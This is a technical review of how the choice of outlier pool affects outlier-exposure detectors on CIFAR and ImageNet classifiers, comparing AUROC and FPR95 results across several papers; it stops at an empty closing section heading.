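For CIFAR classifiers, replacing Tiny Images with Open Images lowers the AUROC of outlier exposure by about five points when CIFAR-10 is the known data and CIFAR-100 images are the test outliers. This removes most of its advantage over a classifier trained without a pool. Scores on far outliers usually change by less than three points, and some rise. Other methods can be much more sensitive to the choice of pool. Replacing one ImageNet pool with another raised the FPR95 of *POEM*, which searches the pool for difficult pictures, from 3% to 24%.

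### Tiny Images against Open Images

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives results for outlier exposure (OE) with both pools. The table shows the AUROC for each pool, each next to the AUROC of a plain classifier trained without a pool.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Plain | OE, Tiny Images | Plain | OE, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.83% | 94.80% | 89.61% | 90.03% |
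| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.91% | 99.48% | 93.52% | 98.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 91.63% | 99.48% | 92.94% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.33% | 79.53% | 76.14% | 75.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.38% | 94.06% | 82.33% | 89.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 76.89% | 95.58% | 79.13% | 99.98% |

On CIFAR-100 outliers, outlier exposure scores 7.0 points higher than the plain classifier when it trains with Tiny Images and 0.4 points higher with Open Images. When the in-distribution and test outlier datasets are swapped, it scores 4.2 points higher with Tiny Images and 0.2 points lower with Open Images.

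Measured by FPR95, the share of CIFAR-100 pictures that the CIFAR-10 classifier accepts falls from 62.9% to 26.1% with Tiny Images, but only from 60.4% to 54.1% with Open Images. When CIFAR-100 is the known data, the task is so hard that even Tiny Images lowers the share of accepted CIFAR-10 pictures only from 82.0% to 79.8%. Open Images raises it from 80.6% to 84.6%.

Results for the far outliers are less consistent. The CIFAR-10 classifier detects them almost perfectly with either pool. With Open Images, the CIFAR-100 classifier does 4.5 points worse on house numbers but 4.4 points better on classrooms.

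These figures don't isolate the effect of the pool, because the training recipes differed. For Tiny Images, the researchers tested networks whose weights Hendrycks and colleagues had published. For Open Images, they trained new networks and added AutoAugment, a procedure that alters the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. The two plain classifiers differ in the same way, and the one with AutoAugment is better on every test in the table. On smooth noise, its AUROC is 92.8%, compared with 78.3% for the other. It therefore left less room for improvement, which makes the gain from Open Images look smaller.

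Comparing the final scores, 94.8% and 90.0%, avoids this problem, but the two scores still come from different training recipes. AutoAugment seems unlikely to explain the gap, since it raised the plain classifier's score on CIFAR-100. If it also helps a classifier trained with a pool, the true gap between the pools is larger than the gap in the table.

Scores also fell for two other detectors that the same researchers trained themselves on both pools, so the published weights do not explain the drop either. One detector has a reject class, and the other combines a classifier with a discriminator that separates known images from the pool. On CIFAR-100 outliers, switching to Open Images lowered the first detector's AUROC from 95.0% to 90.5% and the second's from 95.1% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, the scores fell from 79.3% to 74.9% and from 78.5% to 75.5%. These drops are about as large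 as those for outlier exposure, but again only the Open Images versions used AutoAugment.

### The same comparison with one recipe

Meinke and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, provide a cleaner comparison. They trained one type of network with the same settings on each pool, and a single plain classifier serves as the baseline for both. Their AUROC figures are:

| Known classes | Test outliers | No pool | Tiny Images | Open Images |
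|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 93.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.9% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 76.4% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

The gap on near outliers remains, at 5.0 points for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 classifier's gap on house numbers shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.5, so the recipe probably caused most of that gap in the other paper.

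Random variation in training can't account for the gap on near outliers. When Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with Tiny Images five times, the standard deviation on CIFAR-100 was 0.1 points. But the test is fairly small, with 1,000 outliers from most datasets and 300 images of classrooms, so it is uncertain whether the 1.1 points that Open Images adds for CIFAR-10 are a real improvement.

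Certified detectors show the same pattern. Switching to Open Images lowers the AUROC of ProoD, which includes outlier exposure, from 96.0% to 89.8% on CIFAR-100 outliers. One version of the older detector GOOD drops from 87.2% to 76.7%, but Meinke and colleagues were comparing a published model with one they had retrained using the original code. The retrained model also classified CIFAR-10 less accurately (87.4% instead of 90.1%), so the pool may not be the only reason for the drop.

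They ask other researchers to use the Open Images results in future comparisons. This supports the move away from the withdrawn dataset, and it means new methods have to beat 91.1% on CIFAR-100 outliers instead of 96.1%.

### Does outlier exposure help with near outliers?

In the 2018 experiments, outlier exposure raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about five points. The newer results confirm a similar improvement, but only with the original pool. Open Images gives little or no improvement, so the 2018 result doesn't support a general claim that a large and varied pool helps with near outliers.

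*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes the better results with Tiny Images to the fact that CIFAR comes from that collection. This could matter in at least two ways. Because the images were processed similarly, the network may learn to rely on content, which should also help with other unfamiliar pictures and would make Tiny Images a better pool. The pool may also contain more photographs of CIFAR-100's classes, found by the same searches. In that case, the test outliers are less unfamiliar than they seem, and Tiny Images is only a closer match to this particular test.

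Some evidence for the content explanation comes from using each collection to test a classifier trained with the other. With Tiny Images as the pool, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on Open Images photographs was 90.9%, compared with 83.2% for the plain classifier. With Open Images as the pool, its AUROC on Tiny Images was 92.5%, compared with 91.3%. For CIFAR-100 the contrast is sharper:

| CIFAR-100 classifier | Plain | Outlier exposure |
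|---|---|---|
| Trained with Tiny Images, tested on Open Images | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| Trained with Open Images, tested on Tiny Images | 77.8% | 78.0% |

What the network learns from Tiny Images thus carries over to photographs from another collection, but hardly the other way around. A closer match between the pool and CIFAR-100 would not by itself produce this result. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the training recipes differ here too and both collections show many of the same everyday subjects.

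Networks learn little about these near outliers from Open Images, which is clearest with the discriminator because it doesn't use the class probabilities. When it shared its features with a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 94.8% with Tiny Images but 68.3% with Open Images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC fell from 76.6% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Outlier exposure's scores fall much less because the class probabilities compensate for the poorer pool.

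A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the subject matter of the pool can determine which outliers a network detects, even when every picture comes from the same dataset. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples for a reject class. The network then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Differences in source or resizing can't explain this result, but a pool of two classes is much narrower than any used for outlier exposure in practice.

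Testing both pools on near outliers from a third source, such as Tiny ImageNet, would help, but neither comparison of Tiny Images and Open Images includes that dataset. Another useful experiment would be to train with 300K Random Images, the filtered subset of Tiny Images, and test on CIFAR-100. The subset shares CIFAR's origin, but its makers say they removed the CIFAR classes. If it worked as well as the full collection, similar processing would be the more likely explanation for the advantage of Tiny Images. No comparison in this section uses the subset, but the next section compares it with YFCC-15M.

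### Far outliers and misleading averages

An average over several test sets can hide these differences. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the CIFAR-100 classifier has an average FPR95 of 34.9% with Tiny Images and 35.0% with Open Images. But with Open Images it does worse on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, where it accepts 47.4% of the pictures instead of 34.4%, and better on classrooms, where it accepts 0% instead of 24.0%.

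The two averages also cover different test sets, because each leaves out the classifier's own pool and includes the other one. On the five test sets they share, the average is about 29% with Tiny Images and 27% with Open Images, so the order reverses.

For CIFAR-10, the published averages are 8.3% with Tiny Images and 15.2% with Open Images. On the six test sets common to both, the averages are 5.1% and 10.7%, and most of that difference comes from CIFAR-100. Scores on house numbers, noise, classrooms and faces differ little between the two pools.

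Nor does a very high score on far outliers necessarily mean that the classifier has learned to recognise unfamiliar content. Meinke and colleagues tested their classifiers on several more datasets after training with Open Images. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose as follows:

| Test outliers | No pool | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| LSUN, classrooms | 76.4% | 100.0% |
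| LSUN, resized copy | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| iSUN | 79.4% | 88.3% |

Four of the five sets are scenes, and two of those come from LSUN. Without a pool, the classifier detects all five about equally well. After training with one, it detects the classrooms perfectly but does much worse on the other LSUN pictures. Some of this gap may be due to content, because the classroom set has only one kind of scene. But the widely used resized copy of LSUN has the processing flaws described above, and the pictures in the other sets may have been shrunk much as the Open Images pictures were. The classifier could then be detecting the shrinking as well as the scene. Its AUROC on new Open Images photographs is 99.6%, almost the same as on Places365, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

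### ImageNet-RC against TIN-597

*The Best of Both Worlds* compares ImageNet-RC, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the filtered TIN-597. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it with outlier exposure for 20 more. They tested it on six sets of far outliers: house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes.

Both pools help a great deal with these outliers, and the unfiltered one, ImageNet-RC, helps somewhat more. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure lowered the average FPR95 from 42.0% to 6.6% with ImageNet-RC and to 11.6% with TIN-597. For CIFAR-100, it lowered the average from 74.6% to 22.3% with ImageNet-RC and to 26.9% with TIN-597. The pools differ by less than two points in AUROC, with 98.7% for ImageNet-RC and 97.9% for TIN-597 on CIFAR-10, and 95.3% and 93.5% on CIFAR-100.

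The same replacement affects other methods very differently. The table gives their average FPR95. WOODS is the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, SCONE is designed to balance detection against accuracy on altered images, and DPN is a Bayesian method that predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC as pool | CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as pool | CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC as pool | CIFAR-100 with TIN-597 as pool |
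|---|---|---|---|---|
| *POEM* | 3.3% | 24.3% | 9.9% | 32.7% |
| Energy training | 3.6% | 19.4% | 13.5% | 26.9% |
| DPN | 4.3% | 17.3% | 18.4% | 25.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.6% | 11.6% | 22.3% | 26.9% |
| SCONE | 7.0% | 8.0% | 47.6% | 35.6% |
| WOODS | 7.1% | 7.6% | 38.2% | 36.7% |

For CIFAR-10, changing the pool from ImageNet-RC to TIN-597 exactly reverses the ranking of the six methods. POEM goes from best to worst, probably because the filter for TIN-597 removes many of the difficult images that POEM searches for. For CIFAR-100, the ranking changes without reversing, and SCONE and WOODS do better with TIN-597.

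Whether a pool helps can also depend on the metric. On CIFAR-10, energy scores without a pool had an FPR95 of 32.5% and an AUROC of 89.3%. Energy training with TIN-597 improved the FPR95 to 19.4% but lowered the AUROC to 87.5%. More outliers fell below the acceptance threshold, but the overall ranking of familiar and unfamiliar pictures got slightly worse.

Switching from Tiny Images to Open Images also affected energy training. As described above, it did far worse than outlier exposure at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 when trained with Open Images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 93.8% for energy training with Tiny Images, within a point of outlier exposure. Liu and colleagues had released that Tiny Images model, so the training recipe differs here too.

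The experiments with ImageNet-RC and TIN-597 had no near outliers in the test, so they can't show how filtering out the CIFAR-related classes affects the hardest cases. The paper also gives the size of both the known and the pool pictures as 64 by 64 pixels. CIFAR pictures are 32 by 32, so the researchers would have had to enlarge them, and the blur from enlarging could make these pictures easier to tell from sharper ones.

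### Gains from the same pool also vary

The gains differ widely between papers even when the pool is the same. With TIN-597, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 on far outliers by about 4 points in Wan and colleagues' experiments, but by almost 48 in *The Best of Both Worlds*. The choice of test outliers probably explains part of this difference. Wan and colleagues follow a benchmark that includes the handwritten digits of MNIST, whereas *The Best of Both Worlds* uses more scene datasets.

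Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks, a common and fairly small type, on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and the other with outlier exposure using TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets with new classes, but not on the MNIST digits. They conclude that the features that identify one kind of outlier often don't work for another.

Most of the pools discussed here help detect house numbers, which are digits like those in MNIST but come from photographs. An average over "far outliers" can therefore depend heavily on whether it includes MNIST.

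### What does a pool cost in accuracy?

Outlier exposure usually causes little loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR pictures. In the experiments of Meinke and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 95.0% without outlier exposure, 95.5% with Tiny Images as the outliers, and 94.9% with Open Images. The CIFAR-100 classifier lost about 0.1 points with either pool. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, the loss was at most 0.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100.

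The cost is much larger for known objects in altered pictures. *The Best of Both Worlds* adds random noise to the CIFAR test images and measures how often the classifier still names the right class:

| Training | CIFAR-10 with noise | CIFAR-100 with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | 87.4% | 56.0% |
| Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | 72.6% | 45.5% |
| Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | 80.5% | 46.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC gives a better detection score than TIN-597 but lowers accuracy more, by almost 15 points instead of 7. ImageNet-RC contains pictures of CIFAR's own classes, and training the network to give uncertain predictions for them may make it less able to recognise noisy images of those classes. However, the two pools lower accuracy by about the same amount on CIFAR-100, and the pattern reverses for DPN on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 85.5% with ImageNet-RC and 79.2% with TIN-597.

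The paper's explanation is that training for low confidence on outliers conflicts with confident predictions on altered known images. It supports this with a lower bound on the error:

$$\text{error on altered images}\;\ge\; C-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{test outliers}}\Big[\sqrt{L(x)-\log K}\Big]-2d.$$

The error here is the cross-entropy on known images that have been altered, such as by adding noise. $L(x)$ is the outlier exposure loss on a test outlier, $K$ is the number of classes, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network. The quantity $d$ measures how differently networks of this type can behave on altered known images and on outliers.

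As the predictions on outliers approach an even spread, $L(x)$ approaches its minimum of $\log K$ and the middle term approaches zero, so the lower bound on the error rises. If $d$ is small, the network's predictions on the two kinds of picture can't differ much, so its predictions on altered known images must become more even too.

The bound does not fully explain the experimental results. It limits cross-entropy, which rises when confidence in the right class falls, but accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a nearly even prediction can still be correct. The bound also becomes uninformative when $d$ is large. The researchers argue that $d$ should be limited because some outliers closely resemble known images. This argument seems stronger for near outliers than for the house numbers and scenes in their tests.

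A lower weight on the pool reduces the damage. In a separate series with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC, the paper varies $\lambda$:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Error on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in detection comes with the smallest positive weight, a thousandth of the usual 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.5 lowers the FPR95 by less than three more points and adds almost five points of error. Although the paper describes the settings as the same, these figures don't match the main results, where the error on noisy images was 12.7% without a pool and 27.4% with outlier exposure. The trend within the series is therefore more informative than the exact values.

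The researchers also tried to protect accuracy by penalising changes in the network's predictions on pool pictures during fine-tuning. Combined with outlier exposure, this brought accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images back up from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. The rise is unsurprising, since outlier exposure works by changing those predictions. Their own method, DUL, instead raises a separate measure of unfamiliarity while keeping the uncertainty of the class prediction about the same. With ImageNet-RC, it reached 88.0% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 5.9%, so a pool can improve detection without this loss of accuracy when used with a different training objective.

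Li and colleagues also trained with TIN-597 when they found an accuracy loss of more than 10% under covariate shift. In their experiment, outlier exposure also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas in *The Best of Both Worlds* the same pool lowered it by only 0.2 points. One possible reason is that *The Best of Both Worlds* fine-tunes an already trained classifier at a low learning rate, which leaves more of its original features intact.

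## Do generic pools help classifiers trained on ImageNet?

The inventors of outlier exposure could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, gives this as the reason for leaving the method out of its tests. Outlier exposure had failed on images of 224 by 224 pixels, although it had worked on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64. Hendrycks is also the first author of the paper that introduced the method, so the account is first-hand, but it includes no numbers or explanation. The number of classes is probably not the whole problem, since outlier exposure had already worked well for a classifier with 365 scene classes.

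In later experiments, pools of general photographs, such as Places and YFCC-15M, raised some scores for ImageNet classifiers and lowered others. Pools taken from other parts of ImageNet have done better, but detectors that need no pool often do at least as well.

### 300K Random Images and YFCC-15M on CIFAR

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested outlier exposure on both small and large images in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They began with CIFAR-10 and two outlier pools: the 300,000-image subset of Tiny Images, and YFCC-15M, the captioned Flickr photographs. They used the highest class score before the softmax as the confidence score. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five training runs.

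| Test outliers | No pool | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.49% | 99.21% | 98.97% |
| Textures | 91.54% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| Places365 | 91.64% | 97.32% | 99.61% |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.94% | 99.02% | 98.19% |
| LSUN, resized | 96.13% | 98.53% | 94.46% |
| iSUN | 95.52% | 98.57% | 94.55% |
| Average | 94.38% | 98.58% | 97.55% |

Training with the 300K subset leaves almost no room for improvement. Its lead over YFCC-15M comes entirely from iSUN and the resized copy of LSUN, where using YFCC-15M is worse than using no pool. On the other four test sets, YFCC-15M is slightly ahead, averaging 99.1% against 98.6%. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the 300K subset's lead to its closer resemblance to the test outliers, but the way the images were shrunk may matter here as much as their subjects, since a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with Open Images also gained least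 on iSUN and resized LSUN.

The training recipe also has a much larger effect than this one-point gap. When the same researchers trained with the 300K subset and the official outlier exposure settings, the average was only 88.0%.

The pools differ much more on near outliers. For these tests, Wang, Vaze and Han trained on some classes of a dataset and used other classes, from the same or a closely related dataset, as outliers:

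| Known classes | Test outliers | No pool | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | 92.54% | 96.28% | 90.36% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 95.62% | 99.32% | 93.47% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 91.81% | 98.72% | 89.25% |
| Some Tiny ImageNet classes | Other Tiny ImageNet classes | 81.31% | 80.19% | 81.44% |

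These results suggest that Tiny Images works so well for CIFAR's near outliers because the two datasets' pictures were processed similarly, rather than because they share subject matter. The Tiny Images subset reportedly excludes the CIFAR classes, yet it still helps a great deal on all three CIFAR tests, while YFCC-15M makes detection worse. The advantage also disappears on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures don't come from Tiny Images. However, the filter may have missed some pictures of CIFAR's classes.

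The near-perfect scores are also limited to CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the average over the six far sets was 79.8% without a pool and 79.6% with outlier exposure. Detection improved by nine points on house numbers and on textures, but fell by five to eight points on iSUN and both versions of LSUN. A generic pool can therefore fail to improve average detection even when the pictures are small and there are only a hundred classes.

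### Places and YFCC-15M on larger pictures

Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-50 networks on larger images, with either Places or YFCC-15M as the outlier pool. They report an average AUROC of 82.71% for ordinary training, 78.88% for outlier exposure with Places and 71.51% with YFCC-15M. The individual scores for the last two average 79.06% and 73.97% instead, but the order is the same. The researchers call it surprising that outlier exposure, the best method on small images, struggles on large ones.

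The average covers ten test sets, and only four of them involve an ImageNet classifier. The other six test classifiers that distinguish species of bird, models of car or types of aircraft. Grouping the sets gives a different picture:

| Classifier trained on | Images to detect | No pool | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | New classes (2 sets) | 77.67% | 79.00% | 75.96% |
| Birds, cars or aircraft | New kinds of the same thing (6 sets) | 86.18% | 81.71% | 73.61% |
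| ImageNet-1K | Known classes, altered (2 sets) | 77.32% | 71.15% | 73.07% |

The birds, cars and aircraft account for about three quarters of the loss with Places and more than four fifths of the loss with YFCC-15M. These are hard cases for a generic pool because a network can learn to tell a sparrow from a street scene without learning what separates one sparrow species from another. YFCC-15M must also contain many birds, cars and aircraft, and some may belong to the known classes.

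The altered pictures come from ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and cartoons. Wang, Vaze and Han count it as a success when a detector flags these pictures, because a classifier makes more mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that a good detector should accept a blurry dog as a dog. By their standard, a lower score in that row could be an improvement.

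Wang, Vaze and Han propose a measure called outlier-aware accuracy to reconcile the two aims. It counts a decision as correct if the detector accepts a picture that the classifier gets right or rejects one that the classifier gets wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the measure fell from 0.658 with ordinary training to 0.611 with YFCC-15M, so on this evidence YFCC-15M lowered the detection scores without making the system more useful.

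That leaves the new classes, which are the closest match to the usual outlier test. The outliers are classes from the full ImageNet collection that ImageNet-1K leaves out, divided into an easy and a hard set. Here the result depends on how the detector computes its confidence:

| Confidence score | No pool (easy / hard) | Places (easy / hard) | YFCC-15M (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.16% / 75.01% | 82.20% / 73.45% | 68.44% / 71.60% |
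| Highest raw score | 80.28% / 75.05% | 82.42% / 75.58% | 79.37% / 72.55% |
| Energy | 79.76% / 74.96% | 83.47% / 75.61% | 81.50% / 74.33% |

Places improves the easy set by two to four points with every score and changes little on the hard set. YFCC-15M seriously worsens results with the softmax probability but slightly improves the easy set with energy. For an ImageNet-1K classifier, these experiments show small effects in both directions, and the large failure in the published average comes mostly from other classifiers.

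### Does success depend on overlap?

To explain their results, Wang, Vaze and Han argue that outlier exposure does well when the network represents the pool and the test outliers similarly, and that such a pool is much harder to find for ImageNet than for CIFAR. This explanation fits the formula for the ideal classifier.

They measured likeness with features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its class scores. For each test outlier $x$, they found the $m$ pool images with the most similar features and averaged the distances:

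$$D=\frac{1}{m\,|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} d\big(z(x),\,z(p_j(x))\big).$$

$T$ is the set of test outliers, $z$ gives an image's features scaled to length one, and $p_j(x)$ is the $j$-th nearest pool image to $x$. For example, suppose $m=2$ and there are two test outliers. If the nearest pool images are at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 from one outlier and 0.6 and 0.8 from the other, $D$ is the average of the four distances, 0.5. A second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the pool's features as a whole with those of the test outliers. With both measures, AUROC tended to be lower when the pool was further from the test outliers, for both small and large images.

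In another test, the researchers looked up the nearest neighbours of test images among the known images and the pool combined. The neighbours of textures and scenes were in the pool for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but not consistently for ImageNet classifiers.

I would not read too much into the neighbours, though.

Several of the test pictures came from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R and show known classes, so their neighbours should be known images. The networks had already been trained with outlier exposure, which tends to give outliers and pool images similar features when it succeeds. The overlap may therefore be partly a result of good detection.

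The distances are better evidence, but they show a correlation across test sets that differ in many ways. Outliers that closely resemble the known classes are hard to detect with any pool, and they may also happen to lie far from the pool. Separating the two effects would require pools of the same size, processed the same way, at different distances from the same outliers. The comparison between the 300K subset and YFCC-15M changes the source, size and processing at once.

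In one of their experiments, however, distance to the pool did not consistently predict how well the result worked. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using YFCC-15M as the pool and many different datasets in turn as the known data. CLIP's original training had used YFCC-15M, and they suspect that treating the same photographs as outliers damaged what the model had learned.

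Even if the account is right, it gives limited help in choosing a pool, because in real use nobody knows the outliers beforehand.

### The other 800 classes as the pool

Outlier exposure slightly improves detection of near outliers when the pool comes from ImageNet itself. Zhang and colleagues trained on the 200 known classes of ImageNet-200 and used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as the pool. Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment and added AOE, their variant with softened targets. Both papers use the same plain classifier.

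| Training | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 83.34% | 90.13% | 54.82% | 35.43% |
| Outlier exposure, Zhang and colleagues | 84.84% | 89.02% | not listed | not listed |
| Outlier exposure, Wan and colleagues | 84.51% | 88.21% | 52.55% | 35.18% |
| AOE | 85.57% | 89.24% | 50.83% | 33.08% |
| T2FNorm, a training method without a pool | 82.72% | 93.38% | 55.65% | 25.25% |

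In Zhang and colleagues' runs on ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gained 1.5 points on near outliers and lost 1.1 on far ones. Both changes far exceed the variation between runs, which was under 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100 in the same benchmark, with TIN-597 as the pool, the gain on near outliers was eight points. Since ImageNet-200 pictures are full-size, its near-outlier gain also suggests that picture size alone does not stop the method from working.

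This pattern is consistent with the overlap explanation. The pool and SSB-hard, one of the two near sets, both come from the full ImageNet collection. The far sets instead contain textures, wild plants and animals, and Open Images photographs. Zhang and colleagues had explained their CIFAR results in a similar way.

AOE improves on outlier exposure by about one point of AUROC on both groups. It computes its targets by dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. Suppose an image of a school bus gets raw scores of 4 for truck and 1 each for cat and dog. The ordinary prediction is 0.91 for truck and about 0.05 for each animal. With $T=4$, the target is 0.51 for truck and 0.24 for each animal, so truck is still the most likely class, but by a smaller margin. Training adjusts $T$ along with the network, within a range of 1 to 10. Outlier exposure corresponds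 to an infinite temperature, which makes all three target probabilities equal.

One might expect this to matter more for ImageNet, where many pool classes are closely related to known ones. Yet AOE and all the other pool-based methods that Wan and colleagues tested on ImageNet-200 have a lower far AUROC than the plain classifier, although AOE's FPR95 is better. T2FNorm, which is trained without outliers, has the best average over near and far sets.

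### The full ImageNet collection as the pool

The largest reported gains for an ImageNet-1K classifier come from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used ImageNet-21K-P, the cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection, as training outliers and tested on plants and animals from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes, and textures. Their method, RecOE, works on the classifier's features rather than pushing its predictions towards an even spread across the classes.

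RecOE learns two subspaces, one for known images and one for the pool. A subspace is a limited set of directions, like a flat sheet in a room. Two coordinates describe any point on the sheet exactly, but for a point above it they miss the height. For ImageNet, each subspace has 512 directions, out of about 2,000 in the full feature list. The detector measures how much of an image's features each subspace misses:

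$$S(x)=\|r_{\text{pool}}(x)\|^2-\|r_{\text{known}}(x)\|^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the part of the features outside the pool subspace, and $r_{\text{known}}$ is the part outside the known subspace. A high score means the known subspace describes the image better than the pool subspace does, so the detector accepts the image. During training, the loss makes each subspace fit its own images well and the other's badly, and it penalises directions the two share.

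| Method | Pool | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 76.67% | 75.23% | 68.72% |
| Mahalanobis++ | none | 88.14% | 49.54% | 68.72% |
| Outlier exposure | ImageNet-21K-P | 81.58% | 61.94% | 75.90% |
| RecOE, network unchanged | ImageNet-21K-P | 88.18% | 46.78% | 68.72% |
| RecOE | ImageNet-21K-P | 91.06% | 36.32% | 75.69% |

Ordinary outlier exposure gains almost five points of AUROC here, but some of that gain may come from better classification rather than from the pool. The network without a pool is seven points less accurate, and better classifiers often make better detectors, so the result may not contradict the early warning. A fair baseline would be a network fine-tuned in the same way but without the pool.

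Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, needs no outliers and does considerably better than outlier exposure. RecOE had almost the same AUROC as Mahalanobis++ when Shen and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the two subspaces. It was clearly better only when they trained the network too.

The gain is also uneven. RecOE reaches 98.4% on iNaturalist, where Mahalanobis++ reaches 90.7%, but only 88.8% on textures, where Mahalanobis++ reaches 98.8%. Plants and animals are common in the full ImageNet collection and close-ups of textures presumably are not, so overlap between the pool and the test classes could again explain the difference.

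Shen and colleagues also tried a narrower pool, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a lower AUROC than outlier exposure (80.8% against 85.8%) but a better FPR95 (63.6% against 69.2%). They take this as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a varied pool. RecOE's drop in AUROC from 91.1% with the broader pool suggests that variety does matter, but the known classes also changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear. They also didn't compare against a plain classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method helped.

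### Why are the gains smaller than on CIFAR?

The least convincing explanation is that there is little room for improvement. Wang, Vaze and Han's plain CIFAR-10 classifier already had an average AUROC of 94.4%, and outlier exposure still added four points. On near outliers for ImageNet-1K, maximum softmax probability reaches only 76.0% in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, and the best method in the benchmark reaches 82.2%.

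Outlier exposure faces stronger competition on ImageNet. ASH, which removes many of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy score, raises the far AUROC for ImageNet-1K from 85.2% to 95.7% without retraining. Such methods do not always work well on networks trained with a pool. Wang, Vaze and Han applied ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, to a network trained with the 300K subset, and their CIFAR-10 average fell from 98.6% to 86.9%.

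Too little training is a more plausible cause, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger networks or more time on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for four epochs, but ImageNet is so large that this came to about 80,000 updates, about twenty times as many as in the 2018 fine-tuning on CIFAR, and it was enough for RecOE. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-200 and gained little. The ten-point difference between two recipes on CIFAR-10 shows that training settings can matter a great deal, but none of these experiments varied the length of training while keeping the pool fixed.

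Part of the problem is probably that some pools are too narrow. Places consists of scenes, and the 800 remaining classes of ImageNet-1K cover far less than the more than 10,000 classes of ImageNet-21K-P, which gave RecOE its best result. But variety alone is not enough, because YFCC-15M is much more varied than Places and did worse.

YFCC-15M can also contain photographs of the classes a classifier was trained on, and the more classes there are, the harder it is to collect true outliers. A random photograph is fairly unlikely to show one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but quite likely to show one of ImageNet-1K's thousand.

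## Do pools contain the classes a detector is tested on?

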